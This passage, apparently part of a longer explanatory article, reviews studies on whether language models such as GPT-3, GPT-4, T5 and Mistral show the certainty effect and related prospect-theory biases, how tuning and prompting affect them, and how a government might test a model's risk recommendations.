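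Tuning here means training a model to follow instructions and, for the later tuned version of GPT-3, also training it on human feedback. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or strengthens such biases, although the difference for T5 was not statistically significant. On a slightly different prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the later tuned version of GPT-3 scored 0.43.

A low score before tuning is hard to interpret. A model that always picked the last option on the list would also score 0, and the original GPT-3 almost always did so in another of the experiments. The untuned Mistral model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the researchers showed it a few unrelated questions with answers before the test. Some of the bias may therefore have existed before tuning but gone undetected because the model could not yet follow the question format.

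These models are now several generations old, and later work is mixed. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites earlier research that found the certainty effect in GPT-3 and weaker biases in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, so a language model's departures from expected utility can differ from people's.

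A model's training data may also include Kahneman and Tversky's questions, so the model could repeat the famous answers without having any preference of its own. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) avoids this by testing five models on new scenarios with three options. It also gives them a purely mathematical version of the decision. The paper argues that models may have picked up human attitudes to risk from the language they were trained on. If so, a model could answer a question about a hospital differently from one about a lottery with the same odds.

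Researchers have tried correcting models by telling them about the bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a prompt that explains the certainty effect and other parts of prospect theory, then tells the model to avoid these mistakes "as a rational investor". The prompt wrongly says that people buy insurance because they underweight moderate and high probabilities, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people overweight small ones.

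All of these tests of the certainty effect use gambles, usually over money, and none includes the leading models of late 2026. They do not show whether a model that helps a government plan its safety budget would recommend eliminating the 5% risk or reducing the 30% one. The government could check by asking the model for a recommendation twice, once with the two risks listed separately and once with only the overall chance of survival under each plan.
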